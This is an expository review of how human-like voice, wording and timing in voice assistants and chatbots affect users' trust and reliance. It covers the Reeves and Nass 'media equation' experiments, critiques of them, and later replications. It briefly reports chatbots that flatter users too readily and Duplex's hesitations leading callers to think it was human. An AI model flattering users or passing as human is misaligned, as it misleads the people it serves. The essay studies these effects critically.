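# Human-like voice and manner in talking devices: when they help users and when they mislead them

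## What human-like cues are, and what it means for one to help or mislead

Voice assistants, telephone agents and chatbots with a speech mode answer users in sentences a person might use. For example, a smart speaker that cannot make out a command may reply, "I'm sorry, I didn't catch that." The user learns from this reply that the command failed and that repeating it may help. The reply also contains an apology, the word "I" and an idiom for human hearing. A short error tone would convey most of the practical information without any of these.

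A human-like cue is any feature of a device that resembles a person, such as a voice, a name, an apology or a pause. Designers add these cues because many people find them make a device easier and more pleasant to use. Critics worry that they mislead people about what the device is and how far to believe it. The same apology can help a user in one way and mislead them in another, so we need to ask what a cue changes in the user and how that change can be detected.

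### Four groups of cues

Researchers have no agreed list of human-like cues. Feine and colleagues (2019) counted 42 and sorted them into verbal, visual, auditory and "invisible" cues, such as response time. *Software-Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) summarises their scheme, and chatbot designers still use it, as in *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026). Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, instead sort cues into perceptual, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive ones. For a talking device, it is simpler to sort cues by what a designer can change separately: voice, wording, timing and identity.

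Voice includes pitch, intonation, accent and hesitations. *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which listeners inferred a speaker's height, age and personality from voice alone. An "um" gives the system time to work out its next step, and listeners tend to hear a hesitant answer as less confident, which could be useful when the answer is doubtful. But Google also put "um" into Duplex, a 2018 system that held telephone conversations, and people believed they were talking to a human.

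Human-like wording includes "I", politeness, expressions of sympathy or opinion, and admissions of blame. Mahmood and colleagues (2022), cited by Abercrombie and colleagues, found that users rated a device as more intelligent and likeable when it accepted responsibility for an error with more apparent sincerity. An apology such as "I'm sorry, I didn't catch that" can therefore raise the user's opinion of the device even though it follows a failure. Some wording describes experiences that no machine has. Gros and colleagues (2022) showed crowd workers utterances from nine dialogue systems, and the workers judged 20 to 30% of them impossible for a machine to say truthfully. Human-like wording is also hard to remove. A chatbot that answers a question about sunshine with "I don't have personal experiences" still uses "I" while denying that it is human.

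Timing covers how quickly the device replies, how it takes turns, and small signals such as "mhmm" while the user speaks. Text has timing cues too, such as the three moving dots and word-by-word display, which give an impression of thought. Identity covers the name, gender, face and invented personality that a company gives the device. The groups overlap (pitch suggests a gender, whatever the name), and no single cue makes a device human-like. Abercrombie and colleagues describe a spectrum on which each added cue makes the device a little more human-like.

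### How devices came to sound human

For years, designers had far more control over voice and wording than over timing, because a conventional voice assistant runs three programs in sequence. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text, a second program composes a reply (in recent systems a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots), and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. Most deployed systems still work this way, according to *DuplexCascade* (2026). Each program waits for the one before it, so the delays add up. *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports that the total delay is far longer than the sub-second gaps of human conversation. The transcript also loses much of what the user's tone conveyed.

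The chain has another weakness at its start, where a small separate program has to estimate when the user has finished speaking. Uberti and Malkani, two OpenAI engineers, explain in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* that the device cuts the user off if this estimate is too early and seems sluggish if it is too late.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three stages in the company's work on this problem. The first ChatGPT Voice was a chain of separate models. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled sound within a single model, which shortened the delay, but it still waited for silence and could mistake a pause for the end of a turn. GPT‑Live, released in July 2026, is "full-duplex", meaning that it can listen and speak at the same time. Many times a second it selects whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call on another program, and it says "mhmm" or "yeah" while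 the user talks. Nvidia released a similar open-source model, PersonaPlex, earlier in 2026. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) had already described three ways of building such systems, all in use, including a faster version of the old chain.

By OpenAI's count, more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice or dictation. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced in September 2026 that outside developers could use GPT‑Live‑1, with custom voices and telephone support, so a company's customer line can now speak in the same manner. People seem to like it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that, according to OpenAI, testers preferred the new model to the old voice mode in 75.7% of comparisons. That figure reflects how the conversation felt, and people can enjoy a conversation that gives them wrong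 answers.

In the new design, a familiar signal also loses some of its usual meaning. Between people, "mhmm" is some evidence that the listener is following and will reply sensibly. GPT‑Live passes harder questions to a second model in the background while it keeps the conversation going, so the part of the system that produces the "mhmm" often isn't the part that works out the answer. A smooth exchange is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

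### Belief, social behaviour and reliance

A user who hears "I'm sorry, I didn't catch that" might think the device regrets something. The same user might reply "no problem", as they would to a person, or accept the device's next answer without checking it. Studies often treat one of these reactions as evidence of another, although each can occur alone.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. A user who thinks a device regrets something is anthropomorphising it. Saying "no problem" to the device is a social response, which means behaviour that follows the rules for dealing with people, whatever the user believes about the device. Reeves and Nass's "media equation", the claim from the 1990s that people respond to computers as they respond to people, is mainly about social responses. Psychologists call a social response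 mindless when a cue triggers it and the user never considers whether it is appropriate, so someone who thanks a smart speaker may not have formed any belief about what it is.

People also treat devices socially in some ways but not others. *How does a spontaneously speaking conversational agent affect user behavior?* (2022) points out that people rarely give a voice agent the "uh-huh", the "wow" or the laughter that they give each other. An experiment that finds people are polite to a device doesn't show that they would also confide in it or obey it.

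Reliance is acting on a device's output. Over-reliance means acting on it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the device will do what is needed. Trust often leads to reliance, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, stress that it is neither necessary nor sufficient, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A driver who doesn't trust a navigation voice may still follow it through an unfamiliar city because stopping to read a map is worse.

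In the interviews and think-aloud sessions reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students considered human instructors more credible than AI but turned more to AI, partly because asking a person had social drawbacks. These sessions cannot show how common the pattern is, but they do show that a trust questionnaire would have wrongly predicted that these students would turn more to instructors. Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly conclude in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately.

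Records of real conversations have the opposite gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable answer from a text chatbot. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them and carried on in the rest. Those remaining exchanges should not be counted as over-reliance. The records do not show what users privately believed or whether they checked elsewhere, and the researchers did not test whether the answers were right.

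### A test for "misleads"

To say that a cue misleads people in their decisions, then, one needs to know how often they follow the device when it is right and, separately, how often they follow it when it is wrong. Let *p* be the share of the device's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the user follows, and *b* the share of wrong answers that the user follows. Suppose the question has two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong answer leads to the right result and rejecting a right one leads to a wrong result. The user ends up right in two situations, after following a right answer and after rejecting a wrong one:

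user's accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

This is Schoeffer and colleagues' accounting, expressed as rates. A cue affects *a* and *b* but not *p*, because a warmer voice does not make the answers better.

In an invented example, a user hearing a plain voice follows 87.5% of a device's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones (*a* = 0.875, *b* = 0.4). A friendly voice makes the same user more accepting of every answer, and the rates rise to 95% and 80%. If the device is right 80 times in 100, the user makes 82 correct decisions with the plain voice, following 70 right answers and rejecting 12 wrong ones. With the friendly voice, the user makes 80 correct decisions, following 76 right answers but rejecting only 4 wrong ones. The friendly voice does harm in this case, but the same changes in the rates would help if the device were right 95 times in 100.

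| Share of the device's answers that are right | User's accuracy, plain voice | User's accuracy, friendly voice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 82% | 80% |
| 0.84 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 91% |

The friendly voice adds 0.075 to *a* and 0.4 to *b*, so it breaks even where 0.075*p* = 0.4(1 − *p*), at a *p* of about 0.84. The device therefore needs to give a little over five right answers for every wrong one before this voice is worth having. The numbers are made up and the threshold applies only to this example, but the example shows that the same voice, with the same effect on the same person, can help with one device and mislead with another.

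Overall compliance would not reveal the difference. The friendly voice raises the share of all answers followed from 78% to 92% with the weaker device and from 85% to 94% with the stronger one, so a researcher who logged only that share would count both as successes. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that gets seven of ten decisions right. A person who follows exactly seven of its recommendations can get 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the decisions correct, depending on which seven.

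Measuring *a* and *b* takes care, because a person who "follows" an answer may have held it already. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people therefore decided once alone and again after seeing the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only for cases where the person and the AI disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts acceptance in the same cases, separately for correct and incorrect advice. Where nobody recorded a first decision, it estimates the rates by comparison with a group that got no advice. Rates calculated this way cannot go straight into the formula, which also covers cases where the person and the AI agree. The formula also treats every mistake as equally serious, which is tolerable for quiz questions but wrong for a device that answers questions about both film times and medicine doses.

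Even so, the example bears on a current disagreement about design. Abercrombie and colleagues argue against gratuitous human-like features, largely because they fear over-reliance. Xiao and colleagues respond that designers should tune the strength of such features to match the system's competence. The example supports Xiao and colleagues up to a point, since the friendly voice helped only with the more accurate device. But competence varies from question to question, and a voice that is equally warm throughout doesn't help the user tell a good answer from a bad one. A hesitation that came mainly before doubtful answers could do better, because it might lower *b* while barely changing *a*, which would improve decisions whatever the value of *p*. This would require a system that can identify which of its answers are doubtful.

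This arithmetic leaves out some harms. A user may make excellent decisions with a device and still falsely believe that it has feelings. Users may also tell it secrets or come to depend on its company. Abercrombie and colleagues cite evidence that people respond to a system's disclosures about itself with disclosures of their own, even when the system's are obviously insincere. Each of these harms needs its own measure, and developers have begun to build some. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) includes a separate safety test for emotional reliance, which uses deliberately difficult prompts from real voice conversations. GPT‑Live‑1 scored 0.82 and the older voice mode scored 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test grades only the model's replies, so researchers still have to follow users to learn whether they become dependent.

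## The 1990s experiments in which people treated computers as people

The media equation comes from experiments that Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, two communication researchers at Stanford University, ran with their colleagues in the 1990s. By 1996 they had counted 35 studies that supported it. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass describe their method. A researcher picks a social science finding about how people deal with each other, such as "people like people who flatter them", and replaces the second "people" with "computers" to get a prediction. The researcher then repeats the original experiment with a computer in place of the human tutor or partner, using the same measures, and checks whether the result matches. Lombard and Xu (2021) note that the programme's name, CASA ("computers are social actors"), refers both to the phenomenon and to this way of studying it.

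Researchers who follow this recipe have less room to explain away an awkward result, because the older study fixes their prediction and measures in advance.

### The politeness experiment

People rate someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them than when a third party does. Reeves and Nass's example is Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who used to ask crowds, "How am I doing?" A voter might tell Koch that he was doing well and that evening tell a newspaper's pollster the opposite. In the computer version, a tutoring program takes the mayor's place and a second computer takes the pollster's.

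The researchers ran this experiment more than once. Reeves and Nass describe a version with 22 people, and *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports one with 30. Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 and found no politeness. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the original procedure and figures in detail.

Each student began with a tutoring session at a desktop computer. The screen showed 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and after each one the student marked how much they already knew about the subject. To make the session feel like an exchange, the experimenter said the program would choose facts from a stock of 1,000 to suit the student's knowledge. Everyone actually saw the same 20 facts in the same order.

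The students then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. They believed the questions had objectively correct answers, but none did. In the scoring session that followed, the program gave every student a score of 8 out of 12. It also displayed text praising its own teaching, which said it had supplied very useful facts and had therefore "performed extremely well". This self-praise made it obvious what a polite answer would be.

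Finally, the students rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, such as "competent", "fair" and "friendly". One group did this on the computer that had taught them, another on an identical computer elsewhere, and a third with pencil and paper. Ratings on an index out of ten averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one, with ten people in each group. Students who stayed at the same computer also agreed with each other more, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 per adjective, against 2.5 on the different computer. Reeves and Nass had predicted this too, because polite answers tend to vary less than honest ones.

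The computer had no voice or face, and almost none of the other cues that designers now give to talking devices. Its text called it "this computer", never "I", and avoided words that suggested a self or emotions. It did write in sentences, take turns with the user, and act as a teacher. When the researchers added human speech from a small loudspeaker, they found the same difference in politeness, and Reeves and Nass concluded that the voice had made the exchange no more social. Groups of ten are too small to establish that a voice adds nothing. But if a few written sentences are enough to make people polite, a company cannot prevent social responses just by deleting "I" or flattening the voice.

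It is less clear that the cues misled the students. Both groups had read the same self-praise, so the self-praise alone cannot explain the difference in their ratings. If the students who answered on the computer that had taught them were being polite, they misled whoever read their questionnaires. For this reason, Reeves and Nass advise companies not to let a product collect its own ratings. Similarly, a telephone agent that asks callers to rate the call may collect scores that are too high.

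### Flattery, teammates and personalities

Flattery comes closer to misleading the user. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked with a computer on a shared task. *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004) describes the task as a guessing game in which players suggested questions to improve the program and the program commented on their suggestions. Some players received praise presented as sincere, some received praise they knew was unrelated to their suggestions, and some received neutral comments. Players who knew the praise was empty still reported a better mood than those who received neutral comments, liked the computer more, and thought they had performed better. Their answers resembled those of players who received praise presented as sincere.

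So people drew some encouragement about their own ability from words they knew carried no information. The experiment had about 14 people per group and relied only on their own reports, so it cannot show how long the encouragement lasted or whether it changed any decision. The problem has since become more pressing, and *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies it in chatbots that agree with users and flatter them too readily.

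The teammate experiment did measure a decision. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) gave 56 students the Desert Survival Problem, an exercise in which people rank 12 items, such as a flashlight, a mirror and two quarts of vodka, by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student ranked the items alone, exchanged typed comments about each one with a computer, and then ranked them again. The program produced the computer's ranking by rearranging the student's own, without any expertise, so that an item the student had put second, for example, would come fifth. Every student therefore faced the same amount of disagreement, and the computer's comments on the items were the same for everyone.

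The researchers changed only what they told the students beforehand. They told half the students that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the other half that they were each a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Independently of this, they told half that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count. The table gives an *F*-value for each difference, calculated by comparing the variation between groups with the variation within them. Chance alone would produce a value near 1, and with this many students a value above about 4 is statistically significant.

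| Measure | Effect of sharing an evaluation (*F*) | Effect of the team label (*F*) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling part of a team | 12.46 | 0.88 |
| Feeling similar to the computer | 10.64 | 0.02 |
| Seeing oneself as cooperative | 27.90 | 0.02 |
| Openness to the computer's influence | 14.34 | 0.02 |
| Rated quality of its information | 8.62 | 0.96 |
| Rated friendliness of its information | 4.92 | 0.62 |
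| Moving one's ranking towards the computer's | 10.80 | 0.23 |

Students who expected to share the computer's evaluation moved their rankings closer to its rankings. They also judged its information to be better, although all the students received the same information. A sentence from the experimenter caused this change in reliance, without any human-like cue. Whether the change hurt the students is unknown, because Nass and colleagues measured how close the final rankings came to the computer's, but not how good those rankings were.

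The result fits the media equation less well than Nass and colleagues suggest. In the research on human groups, team labels alone had an effect. One psychologist had made people more open to messages from their own group with little more than badges and a sign on the door. The label had no effect with the computer, and Nass and colleagues responded that labels might also fail between people who knew they did not depend on each other. That may be so, but their method was supposed to take the human result as given. The effect of the shared evaluation could also have an ordinary explanation, since a student whose mark depends on a partner has a practical reason to cooperate with it, whether or not the partner seems like a person.

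Simple cues also seemed enough to give a computer a personality. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) used a standard test to select 48 people with dominant or submissive personalities, then randomly assigned each to a computer with a dominant or submissive style. The dominant computer made assertions, gave commands, displayed high confidence and always went first, while the submissive one asked questions, made suggestions, displayed low confidence and went second. Both conveyed the same basic information. Griffin, in a textbook chapter also called *The Media Equation*, reports that the dominant computer was named Max and told the user to "definitely" rate the flashlight higher, while the submissive one, Linus, suggested that "perhaps" it should go higher.

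People easily recognised the computers' personalities (*F* = 15.92 for ratings of dominance and 24.74 for submissiveness). When a computer's style matched their own personality, they rated it as more competent (*F* = 11.60), found the session more satisfying (*F* = 5.18) and thought better of their own performance (*F* = 9.02). Overall, they rated neither computer as more competent than the other. Psychologists had long known that people tend to like others who resemble them, and Nass and colleagues concluded that this is also true of computers.

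Their conclusion goes a little further than the data, since someone can prefer blunt prose in a guidebook without treating the guidebook as a companion. Under either explanation, the finding about competence is the important one for talking devices. The confidence of the wording was unrelated to the quality of the advice, yet it affected how good the advice seemed, in opposite directions for different people. A hesitant phrase can warn users that an answer is doubtful only if they take it as a sign of doubt, and these results suggest that some will take it as a likeable manner instead.

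### The machine or its programmer

Reeves and Nass argue that participants were not simply being polite to whoever wrote the program. When asked, none of the participants said they had thought about a programmer. Those who had used two computers all assumed that the same person had programmed both, so if their politeness had been meant for that person, they should have been equally polite on both machines.

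Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the objection that people who treat computers as people are thinking of a human behind the machine. All participants had the same session at a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. A second study replaced the programmers with an imagined person elsewhere on a network. In both studies, the two groups responded differently. If participants had been thinking of a human all along, reminding them of one should have changed little.

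Griffin reports that, in a similar experiment with a computer tutor, the group that heard about programmers rated the tutor as less competent and less friendly. This is some evidence against the view that users are kind to computers out of regard for their makers. But the wording also differed between the groups. The tutor's text used "I" when it stood for a programmer and "this computer" when it did not, so the lower ratings could partly reflect this difference.

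These tests make it unlikely that participants had a programmer in mind, but they don't show that participants treated the machine as a person. Dourish, who reviewed *The Media Equation* while at Apple's research laboratory, gives the example of a reader who is annoyed by an article, crumples the newspaper and throws it away. The reader's anger is social, but it would be odd to say they are treating the newspaper as a person. An object can have social meaning for people without being a social actor, and Dourish thinks Reeves and Nass don't allow for this.

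### Old brains and learned scripts

Reeves and Nass explain their results by the age of the human brain. They argue that for nearly all of the 200,000 years *Homo sapiens* has existed, anything that behaved socially was a person. People therefore evolved to react to social behaviour automatically, and they have not had time to evolve a separate reaction to machines. When in doubt, people automatically treat the thing as human. They can override this response, as frightened cinema-goers do when they remind themselves that it's only a movie, but this takes effort and, in the cinema, makes the plot hard to follow. In Griffin's chapter, Nass lists the features of computers that could trigger the reaction: they use language, they respond to what the user did earlier, they fill roles that people used to fill, and they produce human-sounding voices.

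In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) explain people's social responses to computers as mindless behaviour, an idea they take from the psychologist Ellen Langer. In this account, a cue sets off a social script, a learned sequence of expected behaviour for a familiar kind of encounter. A computer that teaches and then asks how it did sets off the script for answering a teacher, and the user follows it without stopping to consider that the computer has no feelings to hurt. Nass and Moon apply the idea to politeness, personality, gender stereotypes and returning favours.

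In an experiment on labels that Griffin describes, everyone watched the same news reports and comedy programmes. Some people saw both on a set labelled "News and Entertainment Television", and others saw each on a set with its own specialist label. Viewers found the news more interesting and informative on the "News Television", and they rated the picture on specialist sets as better. Nass and Moon call this a premature cognitive commitment, meaning that the viewer accepts the label once and doesn't reconsider it. A company might gain credibility in the same way by calling an unchanged chatbot a "health specialist".

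Dourish doubts that the viewers were so thoughtless. American viewers knew that some channels specialise in news and had reasons to expect better news from them. Reeves and Nass considered whether people were thinking of channels and not of television sets, and another of their experiments supported this idea. They then counted the channel as the "medium" and kept the equation. Dourish replies that viewers may simply have applied what they knew about how broadcasters work, which would make their response a reasonable inference that happened to be wrong in the laboratory.

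The evolutionary and mindless explanations often appear together, but they lead to different expectations. A response that comes from an inherited feature of the brain should look much the same in every generation, while one that comes from learned scripts can change as people learn new ones. Reeves and Nass themselves describe politeness as something that adults teach to children. Someone who grows up with machines that talk may learn one set of manners for people and another for machines. The experiments of the 1990s could not distinguish between these explanations, because their participants had grown up before conversational machines were common. Anyone who favors the evolutionary explanation also has to explain why written text on a screen was enough, since writing is far too recent to have shaped the brain as faces and voices might have.

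### What the denials were for

After the politeness experiment, the researchers told the participants what they had predicted. All the participants said confidently that they had not changed their answers to be polite to a computer and never would. Reeves and Nass accepted that nobody had been polite on purpose.

If the participants had said they didn't want to be rude to the computer, a critic could have replied that they were confused about computers or playing along. The researchers had already tried to rule out confusion by choosing people who used computers every day, some of whom wrote programs, and the participants' denials seemed to rule out playing along. That left a response that people neither intended nor noticed, which both the evolutionary and the mindless explanations require.

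People who had not been polite would also deny being polite. Their denial supports an unconscious response only if the difference in ratings has already shown that there was a response to explain. Reeves and Nass are also selective about when to trust what participants say. They discount reports about politeness because, they argue, people cannot observe their own social responses. Yet they rely on reports from the same people to conclude that nobody thought about the programmer, was making believe, or guessed the purpose of the study. If people can be unaware of being polite, they can presumably be unaware of these things too. Sundar and Nass did test the conclusion about the programmer without relying on participants' reports, but the politeness experiments provide no such support for the other two conclusions.

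The denials also explain why Reeves and Nass refused to call the effect anthropomorphism. They define anthropomorphism as a mistaken belief that an inanimate object is human, and their participants held no such belief. Nass, Fogg and Moon add that people who shout at a car or name a guitar do so briefly and knowingly, and that only some people do it. The responses in the teammate experiment, by contrast, ran through a session of about 50 minutes, went unnoticed by the participants, and followed a pattern that the theory had predicted. By 2000 Nass and Moon were listing anthropomorphism among the explanations that could not account for the findings.

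Nass had earlier used the word "anthropomorphism" for these responses. The summary of Nass's 1992 talk *Computers Are Social Actors* says that people with plenty of computer experience "exhibit anthropomorphism", and Nass, Steuer and colleagues (1993) put the word in the title of *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*. Nass's later refusal to use it depends heavily on a narrow definition, which requires a belief that the object is human. Under the broader and more usual definition, which doesn't require that belief, the question is open. Reeves and Nass write that people in their laboratory had "taken great care not to make a computer feel bad", which is hard to describe without saying that, at some level, those people treated the computer as able to feel bad. The questionnaire didn't help settle the question, because it asked everyone how well words like "warm" and "friendly" described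 a session with a machine.

The participants in these experiments already knew that they were using a machine. If Reeves and Nass are right, reminding such users of that fact may not change how they behave. If social responses came from a false belief instead, telling people that a device is a machine would correct the belief and the responses would fade.

### From a few students to "all people"

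Reeves and Nass write that "all people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media." They say the finding held in every group they tested, including children, business people and technology experts. But the politeness result that made the claim famous comes from a comparison of ten Stanford undergraduates with ten others.

With ten people per group, the comparison can detect only very large effects. A difference has to be at least about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so small experiments that find a significant difference tend to exaggerate its size. The figures that Heyselaar reproduces imply a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, which is enormous, especially since nobody noticed the courtesy. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 points on the index. Heyselaar calculated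 that an experiment needs 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

The narrower spread of answers is weaker evidence than it looks. The original analysis treated the 21 adjectives as independent observations, but the same ten people rated all of them. One harsh student in the different-computer group could have widened the spread on most of the adjectives. The seven results of the teammate experiment are not independent either. Nass, Fogg and Moon acknowledge that their questionnaire scales could all be measuring a general liking or dislike of the computer, although their analysis suggested that the scales were distinct.

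Most of the measures were ratings, and people can rate a computer generously with little effort. The teammate experiment partly addressed this by also measuring changed rankings. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, went further and measured work. People gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer, and they worked longer and better for it. There was also some evidence of retaliation. Extra work takes more effort than a friendlier rating, so it is better evidence of a social response.

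The hardest objection to answer is that participants were responding to the experimenter. Dourish argues that in a laboratory the relation between experimenter and subject tends to outweigh the social behaviour being studied. A student who has just used the university's tutoring program may reasonably suppose that the university would like to hear that the program is good. Reeves and Nass reply that no participant guessed that the study was about politeness or that the number of computers mattered. But students in the same-computer group had used only one computer, so they had little reason to guess that the number mattered. People can also try to please an experimenter without knowing the hypothesis.

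This objection explains the results only if the wish to please was stronger on the same computer than on the other one. It could have been, because sending someone to a separate machine, or handing them a sheet of paper, could suggest that the researchers want an independent opinion. Moving also puts a short break between the self-praise and the rating. Changing computers meant changing places too, although Reeves and Nass say that the only difference between the groups was which computer asked the questions. An experiment could separate these explanations, for instance by having some students get up and return to the original machine before rating it, but the reported versions had no such group.

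The politeness, flattery, teammate and personality experiments also had no group that worked with a human. The comparison with people came from older studies with other tasks and other participants. The experiments can therefore show that responses to computers go in the same direction as responses to people, but not that they are equally strong, as the claim "media equal real life" implies. Users who were a fifth as polite to a computer as to a person would still produce a positive result.

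Griffin objects to Reeves and Nass's choice of rules, which came from a tradition in social psychology that studies how one person reacts to a stimulus from another. Many communication scholars think of conversation as two people working out a shared meaning together. The experiments did not test whether people do this with a computer, and could hardly have done so using scripted text.

Reeves and Nass advised Microsoft before these questions were settled. The main example of their influence that Dourish found in the book's preface was Bob, a program in which cartoon characters guided people around a home computer. Dourish writes that most people seemed to regard Bob as an insult to their intelligence.

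## Attempts to repeat the experiments, and rival explanations

In 2022, about thirty years after the original, Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people recruited through Radboud University in the Netherlands. This direct replication kept the original procedure and materials, including the scripts, the facts about American life and the computer's self-praise, which never used the word "I". Heyselaar dropped the pencil-and-paper group, leaving 74 people who rated the tutoring computer on that same computer and 58 who rated it on an identical one in the next room.

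| | Original experiment | Heyselaar's replication |
|---|---|---|
| People per group (same, different computer) | 10, 10 | 74, 58 |
| Average rating, same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating, different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Average spread of answers, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Average spread of answers, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The gap of 1.1 points had disappeared. The difference in ratings was −0.03 standard deviations, and the slight difference in spread was well within what chance would produce. With groups of this size, the true difference in ratings could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3 standard deviations. That range rules out a politeness effect as large as the original one of about 1.6, and even a medium-sized effect of 0.5, but not a small one of 0.2.

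Heyselaar concludes that people no longer treat desktop computers as if they were human. This assumes that they once did, but the original experiment had only ten students per group, so the politeness effect may always have been much weaker than reported, or absent. A single new experiment can't show whether people have changed or the original result was wrong.

Heyselaar also suggests that people may have been polite in both rooms. Many people now assume that all computers are connected, so those in the next room may have thought the tutoring computer would receive their answers. The figures fit this idea fairly well. If people had stopped being polite, both groups should resemble the original different-computer group, with ratings near 4.5 and a spread near 2.5, but both are closer to the original same-computer group. This evidence is weak, though, because students in the Netherlands in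 2022 may use a rating scale differently from Californians in the 1990s, and Heyselaar did not ask participants what they assumed about the network.

The replication used no voice, so it cannot show whether people are polite to a device that speaks. But if a few written sentences don't make people polite after all, a company may be able to make people respond less socially to a device by removing cues such as "I" or a lively voice.

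### Robots, favours, wording and teams

Other researchers tested the same ideas with new devices or tasks. Their failures to reproduce the original results are harder to interpret than Heyselaar's, because the change of device or task could be the cause.

An online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the politeness study by Nass, Moon and Carney, and classes it as failed. In this attempt, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) replaced the computer with a robot. One might expect people to be more careful of a robot's feelings than of a desktop computer's, because a robot has a body and can move. The data did not support the researchers' predictions.

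Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, tried to repeat a 1990s experiment on returning favours. Students at the University of Utah first ranked items for survival in a desert, with advice from a computer. For some, the computer appeared to search its database for 22 seconds, gave useful facts and awarded a score of 47 out of 50. For others, it appeared to search for 2 seconds, gave facts about things like the history of the carbon-filament bulb, and awarded 13. The computer then asked everyone to help it learn about human vision by ranking colours by brightness, for as long as they liked. People in the original experiment had done more of this work for a helpful computer, but in Utah helpfulness made no significant difference.

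The exclusion of some participants and the wide variation among the rest weaken this result. The researchers removed seven of their 61 participants because they had done far more rankings than everyone else. That left 24 people with the helpful computer and 30 with the unhelpful one. Gerritsen and colleagues attribute the imbalance to random assignment, but if most of the seven had worked with the helpful computer, removing them would have hidden the effect the study was meant to detect. The remaining participants did an average of 11 rankings, with a standard deviation slightly larger than that.

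Findings about wording have replicated better. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) reports a near-replication of a 2019 experiment on the "conversational human voice", which is an informal, personal style of writing despite its name. Chatbot messages in this style again increased social presence, the sense of being with someone, which in turn improved people's attitude to the brand. The effects were generally smaller than in 2019, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed. People became far more familiar with chatbots between the two experiments, which might explain the difference, but repeated experiments often find smaller effects than the originals even when circumstances haven't changed.

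Johnson and Gardner (2007) followed up the teammate experiment in *The Media Equation and team formation*. Nass, Fogg and Moon had found that a team label alone had no effect, and Johnson and Gardner suspected that this was because there was no rival team. They assigned 60 Australian students to work alone, on a team of people, or on a team that also included the computers. Students on teams received red or blue cards and sat in a room with signs for the red and blue teams. The computers had team colours only when they belonged to the teams. All the students rated a passage of text and ranked desert survival items, saw the computer's different answers, and could then revise their own.

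Across all 60 students, the teams made no significant difference. Johnson and Gardner had predicted that experience with computers would matter, so they had split the students into two groups at the middle of their self-rated experience. Only the 28 more experienced students showed any effects. They enjoyed the tasks more when they were on a team. But when the computer was on their team, they thought less of its information and moved less towards its answers, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

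Johnson and Gardner explain this by the "black sheep effect", in which groups turn against a member who doesn't fit in. On this reading, the students rejected the computer because they had accepted it as a teammate. That could be true, but if moving towards a teammate's answers and moving away from them both count as social responses, it is hard to see what result would have counted against the media equation. The evidence on experience is also weak. With twenty-eight people in three conditions, there were only about nine per condition. Johnson and Gardner also analysed the experienced and inexperienced students separately, and finding a significant effect in only one group does not establish that the two groups differ.

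### When people believe the partner is a person

A better way to test whether "media equal real life" is to give everyone the same partner, but lead half of them to think it is a program and half to think it is a person. The 1990s experiments on politeness, flattery and teams lacked this comparison.

Johnson and Gardner review several experiments of this kind. In one, Morkes, Kernal and Nass had people work with a partner who made jokes. Those who believed the partner was a computer rated it just as funny, likeable and cooperative as those who believed it was a person, and made as many jokes. But those who believed it was a person laughed more, made more sociable remarks and spent longer on the task. In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), Shechtman and Horowitz used a scripted text conversation and told participants that they were dealing with either a program or someone in the next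 room. Those who thought it was a person did far more to build a relationship.

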